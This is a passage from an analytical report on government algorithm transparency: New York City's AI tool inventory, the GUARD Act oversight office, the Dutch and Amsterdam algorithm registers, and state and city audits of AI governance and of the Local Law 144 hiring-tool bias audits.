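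ACS, by contrast, reports a model that forecasts caseloads so that managers can assign new social workers to the right boroughs. An agency could plausibly have called that an internal staffing matter and left it out. Agencies seem to differ in how broadly they apply the definition. Comparing their totals is therefore unreliable, because an agency that lists six tools may just be more open than one that lists none.

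The definition also leaves out some uses that many residents would consider important:

- A chatbot that answers questions about city services uses AI, but an agency could say that it only provides information and does not help to make a decision. A wrong answer can still lead someone to miss a benefit.
- Software that summarises case files for staff is a borderline case. It doesn't recommend anything, but a caseworker who reads only the summary may decide differently because of what it omits.
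- A tool that affects only city employees falls outside the law. The council ordered a single study of such tools in New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026). The technology office must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

Many ordinary office programs now contain some AI, so a broader definition would make the tools that rank families or patients hard to find among thousands of email assistants. One solution would be a two-part inventory, with a brief line for every AI system and a full entry for those that affect the public. Outsiders could then see which systems an agency had given only a brief line and question its reasons.

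Nobody knows how incomplete the current list is, but an independent search could give a rough estimate. If, for illustration, an auditor went through contracts and interviewed staff in several agencies, found 20 tools that met the definition, and saw that 12 of them were on the list, the list would be about 60 per cent complete. Since the list has 86 tools, the true total would be about 143. This method would probably give too low a total, because tools that agencies fail to report are often harder for an auditor to find. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported that the state comptroller had concluded, without giving a total, that the city still lacks a complete inventory of its AI tools.

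Even so, the list gives the council much more information than the task force had in 2018. Gutiérrez could ask about the façade tool because the buildings department had reported zero. Without the list, the department could have avoided giving a number.

### The three laws in the GUARD Act

The council passed the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act, a package of three bills, on 25 November 2025, about five weeks before Adams left office. The main bill passed by 48 votes to none, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The bills became law either because Adams signed them or because he neither signed nor vetoed them within 30 days, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists their numbers.

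| Law | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Local Law 188 of 2025 | The city must create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, assess risks before deployment, receive complaints and take corrective action |
| Local Law 193 of 2025 | The office must set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public |
| Local Law 195 of 2025 | The office must publish a list of the AI systems that it has assessed before deployment |

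The office must also set up a public platform for comments and questions about specific tools, and send the council and the mayor a summary of its assessments. The platform would give residents a place to complain about a tool, which Local Law 35 did not provide. It would be most useful to people who know that a tool affected them, but most families scored by ACS do not know this.

The standards in Local Law 193 must cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, according to the New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office, other AI initiatives* (2025). The law leaves the details to the new oversight office. This lets the city update the rules as technology changes, but it also leaves open how accurate a model must be and how large a difference between racial groups is acceptable. If the office wanted to avoid conflict with agencies,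 it could set very easy standards and still comply with the law.

Local Law 195 would be more useful together with the older list. Anyone could compare the yearly list of tools in use with the new list of assessed tools, and a tool that appears only on the first probably went into service without an assessment. This comparison would work only for new tools. ACS has used its case-selection model since 2018, so it is too late to assess it before deployment. The office could examine the model under its general duty to analyse agencies' tools, but the law on the public list would not require it to include the result.

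The bills drew criticism from several sides when the council discussed the first drafts in October 2024. The technology office said that its Action Plan already included risk assessments, and that a new office might unintentionally undo existing work and overlap with the city's human rights commission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). The worry about duplication was reasonable, but the technology office's assessments were voluntary, so an agency with a risky tool could decline one.

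Civil liberties groups thought the drafts were too weak. The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed all three because they lacked clear requirements and covered too little, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024). Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, wanted a temporary halt to AI use in sensitive areas and real enforcement authority for the new office, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024).

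The council seems to have adopted part of what was proposed. The draft required the office to analyse, advise and recommend, but did not mention corrective action. The summary of the version that passed does mention it. The council did not adopt the proposed halt.

### Who controls the new office

The office, which its sponsors call independent, would be separate from the agencies whose tools it examines but may depend heavily on the mayor. Under the draft of New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, the technology commissioner would set up the office after consulting the commissioner of investigation. The mayor would appoint the director and could give the office other duties. If the director resigned or the mayor removed them, the mayor would have 90 days to appoint a successor. The draft set no fixed term for the director, did not limit the reasons for dismissal and gave the council no vote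 on the appointment. The council amended the bill before passing it, so the final arrangements may differ.

A director whom the mayor appoints and supports can get records from reluctant agencies quickly, and the mayor can order most of those agencies to stop using a tool. A body that answered only to the council might have to fight for access. But a mayor who has promised savings from software could ignore the director's warnings or appoint a new director who won't raise concerns. The elected comptroller does not face that pressure, but usually examines a system only after an agency has started using it.

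It is also unclear whether the office itself can block a tool. "Corrective action" could mean ordering an agency to switch off a model, or only asking it to retrain its staff. The council's published description does not include a power to prohibit a tool or to delay it until an assessment is complete. An agency that broke the standards in Local Law 193 would be breaking city law, but someone would have to enforce that law, and the office and most agencies would answer to the same mayor. The GUARD Act therefore adds at least a strong adviser on stopping or changing systems, and possibly more if the mayor supports the director.

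In comments to City & State, John Paul Farmer, who was de Blasio's chief technology officer, asked whether the office would be part of the city's approval process and whether it could work fast enough. Agencies reported 31 more tools in the 2025 yearly list than in the 2024 one. If the office had to assess that many new tools each year, it would need to finish one about every 12 days, while also handling complaints and examining older tools. It would probably have to check most tools briefly and save full assessments for those that could do serious harm.

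### The missed opening date

The city was due to set up the office by June 2026. In the summer, City Hall said that work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. It had announced nothing more when Route Fifty reported on the state audit, shortly before schools reopened in September. The city does not appear to have announced a director or an opening by early December.

The new office's delay matters more than usual because the council made all three laws depend on it. Until it starts work, there is nobody to write the standards or carry out the assessments that the public list is supposed to show. Some delay is normal for a new office, especially after a change of mayor, and Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. Gutiérrez's staff had prepared a memo to help his administration avoid a stall, and City Hall may be hiring without publicity.

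The office is harder to abolish than the algorithms officer was. It has a basis in the city charter, so a mayor would need the council to repeal the law. A mayor who did not want the office could still leave posts empty or appoint a weak director. The council can respond by calling officials to a hearing or using its vote on the budget, but it cannot hire the staff itself.

The next yearly list is due by 31 March 2027, and the sponsors intended the new office to take over the reporting. The draft law would also have required agencies to report the tools they planned to use the following year. If the final law kept that requirement, the council and residents would for the first time learn about some systems early enough to object.

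## What algorithm registers in Amsterdam and other cities have revealed

Amsterdam had described 69 algorithms in a public register by June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), up from three when the city opened its register in 2020. The newer entries include tools for welfare, debt and face comparison, which early critics doubted a city would ever list. But participation is still voluntary for Dutch municipalities, and about four in ten have published nothing. Campaigners and regulators, who might be expected to use the registers most, have not found them very helpful.

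An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, describing their purpose, data and safeguards. New York's yearly list of algorithmic tools is similar but compulsory, whereas the Dutch registers began as a voluntary experiment.

### From two cities to a national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities in the world to launch algorithm registers when they launched theirs together on 28 September 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, counted five systems in Helsinki's register and three in Amsterdam's. A city official said at the time that Amsterdam would extend its register to all the city's algorithms, according to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments*.

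The two cities worked with Saidot, the Finnish company that built the software for both registers. Their white paper, *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), mentions more than thirty AI projects under way in the cities, so the first eight entries covered about a quarter of them at most.

The white paper proposed that each entry should explain what a system is for, whom it affects, what data it uses, how staff can intervene and what could go wrong. It also asked for some things that New York's law does not require:

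- how the city measures the system's performance and tests it for unfair bias
- how the people affected took part in designing it
- which trade-offs between risks and benefits the city made, and why
- the name, email address and phone number of someone responsible

Haataja and colleagues also wanted cities to list systems early enough for residents to comment before an agency started using them.

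The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in December 2022, after parliament called for one. Amsterdam merged its own register into it on 1 January 2025. The merger put all the descriptions in one place and reduced the city's management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Sharing the fixed cost was sensible, but Amsterdam gave up control of the template for entries. If its council now wants every entry to include an error rate, it has to persuade the interior ministry or publish the figures somewhere else.

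### What one entry tells a resident

One current entry on the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page describes the application form for the Bbz, a benefit for self-employed people in financial difficulty. The form uses a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. Depending on the answers, the applicant either receives the benefit automatically or an employee investigates the application. The city classes the form as "impactful" and in use, and lists a DPIA, a review of the risks to people's personal data, under impact assessments.

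Suppose a baker applies and doesn't receive an automatic award. The summary describes automatic awards but no automatic refusals, so the baker can infer that an employee now has the application, and can ask the city what needs investigating. A lawyer or journalist could request the DPIA under the Dutch freedom of information law. Without the entry, the baker, lawyer or journalist might not know that the decision tree or the DPIA existed.

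The summary leaves out which answers trigger an investigation, how many applicants the form sends to an employee, and whether it sends some groups more often than others. The city might reasonably keep the triggers secret, because applicants could change their answers to avoid them. Digital Government reports that the Dutch competition authority describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms to avoid undermining its own investigations. But the city could publish how many people the form refers for investigation without helping anyone cheat.

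The baker could not challenge a refusal through the register and would have to use the normal objection procedure. The Bbz form is an easy case, since everyone who fills it in knows they have used it. Amsterdam also lists a system for finding people at risk of poverty before they fall into serious debt or lose their homes. Residents can read in the register that this system exists, but they can't look up whether it has singled them out.

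Amsterdam's entries also show which kinds of assessment the city has done. The city last changed 55 of them between 9 and 17 September 2025. Of these, 22 described "impactful" algorithms in use:

| Assessments listed | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| A human-rights assessment, alone or with others | 2 |
| Only other assessments, mostly of privacy | 16 |
| Field left blank | 4 |

One of the four blanks is for a face-comparison system that helps staff catch people who try to register with a lookalike's identity document. Staff may have forgotten to fill in the field, so a blank doesn't prove that the city skipped the assessment. A council member could find out by asking to see the assessment.

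Ten of the 55 entries describe systems that Amsterdam no longer uses, including tools to detect illegal holiday lets and illegal subletting. Keeping these entries is useful because residents can ask why the city stopped using a system and whether anything has replaced it. The city was less careful in the register's first year, when it took two entries off the home page without clearly explaining why. One of them described a system to monitor whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

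### How complete the registers are

On 5 June 2026 the national register held 1,450 descriptions, about 40 per cent more than in July 2025. About 195 of the country's 342 municipalities had published at least one. Roughly 90 had joined but published nothing, including Maastricht, Zwolle and Zoetermeer, each with more than 100,000 residents. Nearly 60 had not joined.

This is an improvement on the previous summer. In July 2025 the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered no algorithms. Nor had more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at arm's length from the ministries. Only 5 per cent of the registered algorithms had a fundamental-rights assessment.

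The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sent freedom of information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities, asking for existing documents about how they handled algorithms. Its December 2025 study, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, reports that only Nijmegen replied within the four weeks the law allowed, and that only four of the ten released the documents at all. The group also found that the municipalities kept poor inventories of their own algorithms.

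The table compares those responses with the number of entries each of the ten had in the national register six months later.

| Municipality | Entries, June 2026 | Released the documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 69 | Yes, late |
| Utrecht | 45 | Yes, late |
| The Hague | 43 | No |
| Rotterdam | 28 | No |
| Groningen | 15 | Yes, late |
| Almere | 15 | No |
| Tilburg | 13 | No |
| Eindhoven | 6 | No |
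| Nijmegen | 4 | Yes, on time |
| Breda | 2 | No |

The number of entries in a city's register evidently does not determine how quickly it answers requests for documents. Nijmegen may have been fast partly because it had fewer documents to collect. The late replies are more worrying than they look, because a city that knew what software it had could probably have found the documents within a month. Bits of Freedom campaigns for tighter rules, but the response times are a matter of record.

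The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a municipality uses algorithms. Asten, a town of about 17,000 people, has 13 entries, as many as Tilburg, which has more than ten times its population. Breda, with over 180,000 residents, has two entries but surely uses more algorithms that belong in the register. Amsterdam's total includes software that models groundwater and a tool that locates lampposts, so it is not directly comparable to New York's 86 tools, all of which are supposed to materially affect the public.

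Some municipalities that share staff have the same number of entries. The small municipalities of Alphen-Chaam, Baarle-Nassau and Gilze en Rijen, which have a joint civil service, have six each, while Blaricum, Eemnes and Laren have two each. Each group has probably described the same systems three times. If so, the national total overstates the number of different algorithms, but the entries also suggest that small towns can take part when they divide the work.

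A zero on the dashboard can also be misleading. Amsterdam's public health service is shown as not having joined, but the municipality's own entries include the service's AI-generated video presenters, which are meant to reach residents who speak little Dutch or have low literacy.

Nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms missing from the register. If each of the nearly 150 municipalities that don't take part listed three algorithms, which is typical of the smaller participants, the register would gain about 440 entries. It would still lack any algorithms that participating municipalities have failed to report. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report in the local government trade publication Gemeente.nu, described the existing entries in October as incomplete and the algorithms that municipalities buy as a blind spot.

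### Who looks at the registers

The only published visitor figures date from July 2023, when the state secretary for digital affairs told parliament that the national register had received just over 10,000 visitors since its launch, or about 400 a week (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). That is very few for a country of almost 18 million people, although the register then held only 123 algorithms and the figure excludes visits to Amsterdam's own site. Use may have grown since. There appear to be no figures on how many residents have sent comments through the registers, or on whether a comment has changed a system.

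A register with few readers can still be useful, just as one journalist who reads a city's accounts can inform thousands of people. The experience of expert readers is therefore better evidence of a register's value than the number of visits. For *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that fill in registers and others from regulators and campaign groups that might use them. The regulators and campaigners did not currently find the registers useful. The study also found that public organisations were selective about what they disclosed.

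Part of the problem is the quality of the entries. In the interior ministry's user research, *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, the improvements people most wanted included fewer empty or badly completed fields and easier browsing. *The map is not the territory* (2025) reports that auditors and researchers have found Rotterdam's register too technical for most residents and not technical enough for experts.

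That paper proposes treating a register as a gateway. Each entry would briefly explain a system and direct readers to assessments, contracts and people for more detail, so the entry itself would not need to be complete. This would suit the Bbz form well, because the baker could read two paragraphs and the lawyer could open the DPIA. It would work only if the documents existed and the city was willing to release them, and most of the ten largest municipalities did not release theirs to Bits of Freedom.

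### Floridi's case and the "Dutch comfort" critique

Floridi welcomed the two registers within a month of their launch. He argued that they presented AI as an ordinary city service, subject to the same standards as any other, and that cities could easily add more systems and copy one another. He also claimed that it did not matter whether anyone checked a register, because the possibility that someone might be watching would alone improve officials' decisions. He acknowledged that openness alone might not earn trust, and he wanted residents to help design systems and their feedback to have "real teeth".

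Cath and Jansen (2021) replied to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort*. They called the registers a laudable first step but thought he had romanticised them. The entries they saw covered uncontroversial tasks such as parking control and chatbots, and none covered welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. They thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely to be added, and that listing only harmless ones could become "ethics theater", which reassures the public without protecting it.

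The forecast was too pessimistic on this point, at least for Amsterdam. The city now lists a system that deducts other income from social assistance, one that builds a combined picture of low-income households, and one that helps decide where to put surveillance cameras. It also lists Smart Check, a discontinued model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. But Amsterdam is the most open Dutch municipality, and the forecast may have been right elsewhere. The documents Bits of Freedom obtained showed that cities often applied their most complex and invasive algorithms to people on benefits, teenagers and residents of so-called problem neighbourhoods. Residents of a city with two entries, or none, have little chance of finding such a system in the register.

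Cath and Jansen also objected that Amsterdam's register covered only the municipality's own systems. It described the city's parking-control cars but not the scanning cars that companies drove through the same streets, and it omitted police trials of facial recognition. Amsterdam has since moved to a national register, which partly answers this objection because other public bodies can publish on the same site, though many don't. By June 2026, only six of the 25 safety regions, which coordinate firefighting and disaster response, had published anything. Private companies' systems remain outside the register.

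Floridi's claim about being watched has some support. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers might have a disciplining effect on the organisations that fill them in, and called them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official who has to name the person responsible for a system and list its assessments may notice that no one is responsible or no assessment has been done. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that being open pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own work.

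This effect would come largely from filling in the form, so it could occur even if nobody visited the site. That fits Floridi's view that actual readers are unnecessary. However, the evidence consists mainly of interviews, and people who maintain a register have reason to believe that the work is worthwhile. A stronger test would compare how often officials corrected registered systems and similar unregistered ones. The blank fields also suggest that any effect is weak. Amsterdam left the assessment field empty for a system that compares people's faces, which it would hardly have done if the possibility of being watched were enough to prevent such gaps.

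The two sides differed most over whether a city should use a given system at all. Cath and Jansen complained that a register records systems after officials have decided to use them, when the harm may already have happened. Four of Amsterdam's 55 entries, however, describe systems still in development, including a site that matches jobseekers with vacancies. Residents can therefore object before the city starts using these systems, which readers of New York's list cannot do. But an objection to a Dutch entry has no legal force, even to delay a system.

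### Getting information from vendors

A city cannot describe software properly if the company that sold it won't explain how it works. Haataja and colleagues warned in 2020 that cities might have to renew some supplier contracts to overcome concerns about intellectual property.

Amsterdam's answer was to write standard clauses for its contracts with vendors of algorithmic systems. They distinguish three kinds of information:

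- **Procedural transparency.** The vendor explains the choices and assumptions behind the system and the data it used. This helps the city to write a register entry.
- **Technical transparency.** The vendor gives the city or its auditor access to the technical workings, such as the source code. The city does not have to publish what it sees, so the vendor can protect its trade secrets.
- **Explainability.** The vendor helps the city explain to a resident why the system produced a particular result.

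In the Bbz example, procedural transparency would tell a council member why the form asks certain questions, technical transparency would let an auditor test the decision tree, and explainability would let the baker find out which answer had led to an investigation. (The clauses would apply only if the city had bought the form from a vendor.)

This is a way of setting terms, one of the five powers, and it needs no new law. The city has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the vendor still wants the contract. Afterwards, the vendor can charge for the information or refuse to provide it, and replacing the system is slow and expensive. A small town has less bargaining power, but it can copy Amsterdam's wording without paying lawyers to write its own. The clauses later became the starting point for the European Union's model contract terms for public buyers.

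How often Amsterdam enforces the clauses is much less clear. The city registers purchased products, including a Salesforce chatbot and a PolyAI voicebot, and lists a DPIA and an ethical review for each, so it must know a fair amount about them. But the vendors might have supplied that information without the clauses. Better evidence would be a count of the contracts that contain the clauses, or a case in which the city used them to obtain something a vendor had refused to hand over, but neither seems to be public. Gemeente.nu describes purchased algorithms as a blind spot, which suggests that model clauses have not solved the problem for Dutch municipalities in general.

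A council could fairly easily find out which current software contracts include the clauses, and when each contract ends, by asking its executive for a list. The council would then know which vendors already have to answer questions and when it could next impose the terms on the others.

### Whether registration should be compulsory

The data protection authority wants the law to require public bodies to register their algorithms. It argues that a complete register lets an organisation's staff and outsiders check what is in use. It also points out that the EU's database of high-risk AI systems will not replace the Dutch register, because many consequential algorithms contain no AI. The Bbz form is probably one of them, since a fixed decision tree can award a benefit without machine learning. Bits of Freedom also wants registration to be required by law, but only for high-impact algorithms.

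In September 2025, the government decided that a legal duty to register algorithms was not yet appropriate, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Officials feared that it would slow registration and take a great deal of time and money. The ministry instead proposed turning the government's existing guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent auditor could check. A municipality's executive would then have to answer to the elected council for the auditor's statement. The ministry also asked the state's audit service to test whether register entries were accurate and complete.

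The plan would give municipal councils a regular outside check to discuss with the people responsible, which New York's council lacks under its disclosure law. Its success depends on whether municipalities know and follow the standards. In October 2026 Gemeente.nu reported that municipal staff often did not know about the guidance, that it was too complex, and that in many places it was not followed in practice. If so, the first audits would mostly find that staff had not applied it, and a council could at least act on that finding.

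Political pressure seems to have some effect even without a law. Ministries had promised parliament that they would register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. The national register gained about 54 descriptions a month between July and December that year, but about 22 a month in the first half of 2026. The promise can explain only part of the difference, because the register contained just 41 high-risk systems in June 2026. The ministry's target of 1,600 descriptions by the end of the year may encourage organisations to add easy entries, such as traffic lights, before difficult ones.

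San Francisco passed an ordinance in late 2024 that requires its chief information officer to publish an inventory of the AI that city departments use. Departments must answer questions on topics such as training data, accuracy and tests for bias. If they answer fully, residents could learn how often a system makes mistakes as well as what it is for. But like New York's list, the inventory relies on departments to recognise and report their own AI.

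A Dutch duty to register would probably help residents most in municipalities that have published nothing, because their councils could no longer treat that as normal. It would help less in Amsterdam, which has a greater need for better entries. A separate decision on human-rights assessments may matter more there. The state secretary, van Marum, promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether the government would make these assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm. If it does, Amsterdam may have to carry them out for many of the 20 "impactful" algorithms in use whose entries listed no assessment in September 2025.

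## What auditors found when they checked

City agencies largely write their own entries in New York's list of algorithmic tools and in the Dutch registers. An audit, in which someone outside the responsible agency checks whether a system or law works as claimed, can test these entries. Audit findings so far have been unfavorable. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies under the city's law on hiring software and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

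The main audits in New York and Rotterdam came from three bodies, which answer to different people.

| Published | Auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Rotterdam Court of Audit | City council | The city's use of algorithms |
| February 2023 | New York State Comptroller | State voters | AI governance at four city agencies |
| 2 December 2025 | New York State Comptroller | State voters | Enforcement of the city's law on hiring tools |
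| 30 December 2025 | New York City Comptroller | City voters | The MyCity website and its chatbot |

All three bodies can demand records from the city and publish what they find, but they cannot order an agency to change a system.

### Four agencies without rules for their AI

State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's auditors examined how New York City's child-welfare agency (ACS), police, education department and buildings department governed their AI between January 2019 and November 2022. None of the four had a formal policy for tracking the purpose of its AI tools or the results of using them, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

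Only ACS kept detailed records of its tools. It also gave the auditors evidence that it had tried to reduce bias in its AI tools, which include the model that picks investigations for review. Much of the criticism of that model draws on ACS's own documents, so an agency with worse records may attract less criticism than it deserves.

The police told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such software, had evaluated their facial recognition tool. The auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool had to be. If a tool wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people's faces, searching a million photographs for one suspect will produce about ten false matches, and a police force that hasn't set an acceptable error rate can't judge whether that is too many.

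The buildings department told the state auditors that it used no AI itself but let the inspectors of building façades use it. The department did not think it was responsible for overseeing the inspectors' AI, and it kept no record of their tools. This is why it had reported no tools, which the technology office could not explain at the council's hearing in October 2024. New York's disclosure law covers the tools of city agencies, so perhaps nobody is recording the AI that private firms use to meet a city safety requirement.

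The auditors also found gaps in the city's public reporting. The education department had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. The probation department did report some tools in 2020, but the city left them out of the published list and told the auditors that it did not need to disclose them. Altogether, agencies reported 23 tools that year and the city published 16. The other seven may not have met the legal definition, but residents could not know that anyone had considered them. A tool can therefore be left out either by the agency that uses it or by the office that compiles the reports.

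In the 25 months that De Blasio's executive order on algorithms had been in force, the city set up a system for reporting algorithmic tools, but it wrote no policies on their fair use and created no way to handle complaints. City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that bringing the technology offices together had put the city in a strong position to coordinate its approach.

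### The state's return in 2026

DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026, three and a half years after the audit. According to Smart Cities Dive, the office found that the city had "partially implemented" all three original recommendations, which were to adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to fill them.

By April 2026 the city had written definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a risk assessment process. It had not settled how agencies get approval for a tool, what uses are acceptable, how to ensure data quality, or how to monitor accuracy and bias. Route Fifty reported that agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The technology office responded by citing the record number of tools in its latest annual list, which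 does not address the auditors' objection that agencies decide what to report.

The vague wording of the recommendations probably made slow progress easier. A city can work on a "governance structure" for years and truthfully describe it as partly finished. If the auditors had told the police to set a minimum accuracy for facial recognition within six months, anyone could have checked whether they did.

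### How the hiring law works

New York City's Local Law 144 became law in December 2021, the last month of Mayor de Blasio's term, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of those audits. It applies to private employers in the city and to city agencies when they hire or promote staff.

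The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in those decisions, though the city's rules narrowed this to cases where the software's output is the only factor, counts more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

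The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. To get it, the auditor divides the selection rate of each group by the selection rate of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 50/100 = 0.5
- Women's selection rate: 40/100 = 0.4
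- Women's impact ratio: 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This tool just passes, but it would have failed with a ratio of 0.78 if it had advanced 39 women.

The result can depend heavily on applicants who don't state their sex. Suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. The published figure would be 0.8 in either case. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule once they allowed for such missing data.

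Some tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could publish equal shares even if it interviewed hardly anyone from one group.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might lose a discrimination case under other laws. The law relies on publicity to make employers improve their software, so it can work only if employers publish their audits and people can find them.

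### Few published audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. These documents were often in different parts of a site, where a jobseeker would struggle to find them.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover their tool because a person still makes the real decision. An outsider can't tell these employers from those ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

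The students collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8. The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones would, because an employer that receives a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The high ratios therefore don't necessarily mean that most hiring tools treat men and women, and different racial groups, fairly evenly.

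Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had one, although more than 98 per cent of them use software to handle applications. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, deleting the tool's earlier results. A public archive would cost the city little and save later researchers the same work.

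### The same 32 companies, checked twice

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which handles consumer complaints and workplace rights, enforces Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law, and that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

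Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the state comptroller's auditors tested how complaints reached DCWP by calling 311, the city's helpline, as if to complain about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools.

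DCWP told the auditors that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law. If the helpline treated jobseekers as it treated the auditors, about a quarter of those who called would have got through. Far more jobseekers never call, because an employer that breaks the law by not telling them about its software also leaves them unaware that they have grounds to complain.

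The auditors then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had identified one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. A full investigation might have cleared some of these, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a gap.

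The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All had published a bias audit, so they had made at least some effort to comply. The review did not cover employers that had published nothing, which may include the worst offenders.

Lack of money explains some of DCWP's weak enforcement, but the department could have done better with what it had. It had written an enforcement workbook that would have cost very little to follow, but did not use it. It had also arranged for the city's technology office to help with technical questions, but did not consult that office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

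The auditors made 13 recommendations. DCWP agreed to adopt ten in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more use of the technology office. It declined to research why so few people complain, to look for offenders without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Those refusals weaken the rest of the response, because the department still depends on complaints that hardly anyone makes.

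### A tougher department in 2026

Enforcement may now be changing. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn was advising companies to reassess how they complied with city rules, in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

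The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine, in an autumn speech, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But much of the department's new activity concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to assume that little visible enforcement meant low risk. The city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 by mid-November.

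In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, according to Hoodline (2026). The office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and access to city services. Its director would answer to the commissioner, so how vigorously the office worked would depend on who was commissioner. A resident with a complaint about city software might also have to choose between this office and the one required by the GUARD Act.

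Other governments have tried different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a discriminatory result is itself a breach of the law. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that draws on New York's but drops the compulsory bias audit and relies on notices to applicants. Dropping a feature that had worked badly is roughly what laboratory federalism predicts, but it may also reflect lobbying by employers against the audits. Connecticut could have kept the audits and added a public archive, which would have addressed one of the known faults.

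### What a hiring law can show about public services

Local Law 144 mostly governs private companies, whose records a city often struggles to obtain. Overseeing its own agencies should be easier, because a mayor can order the benefits office to list its software but cannot order a bank to do so. The low number of published audits is therefore weak evidence of how well New York could find the tools in its own departments.

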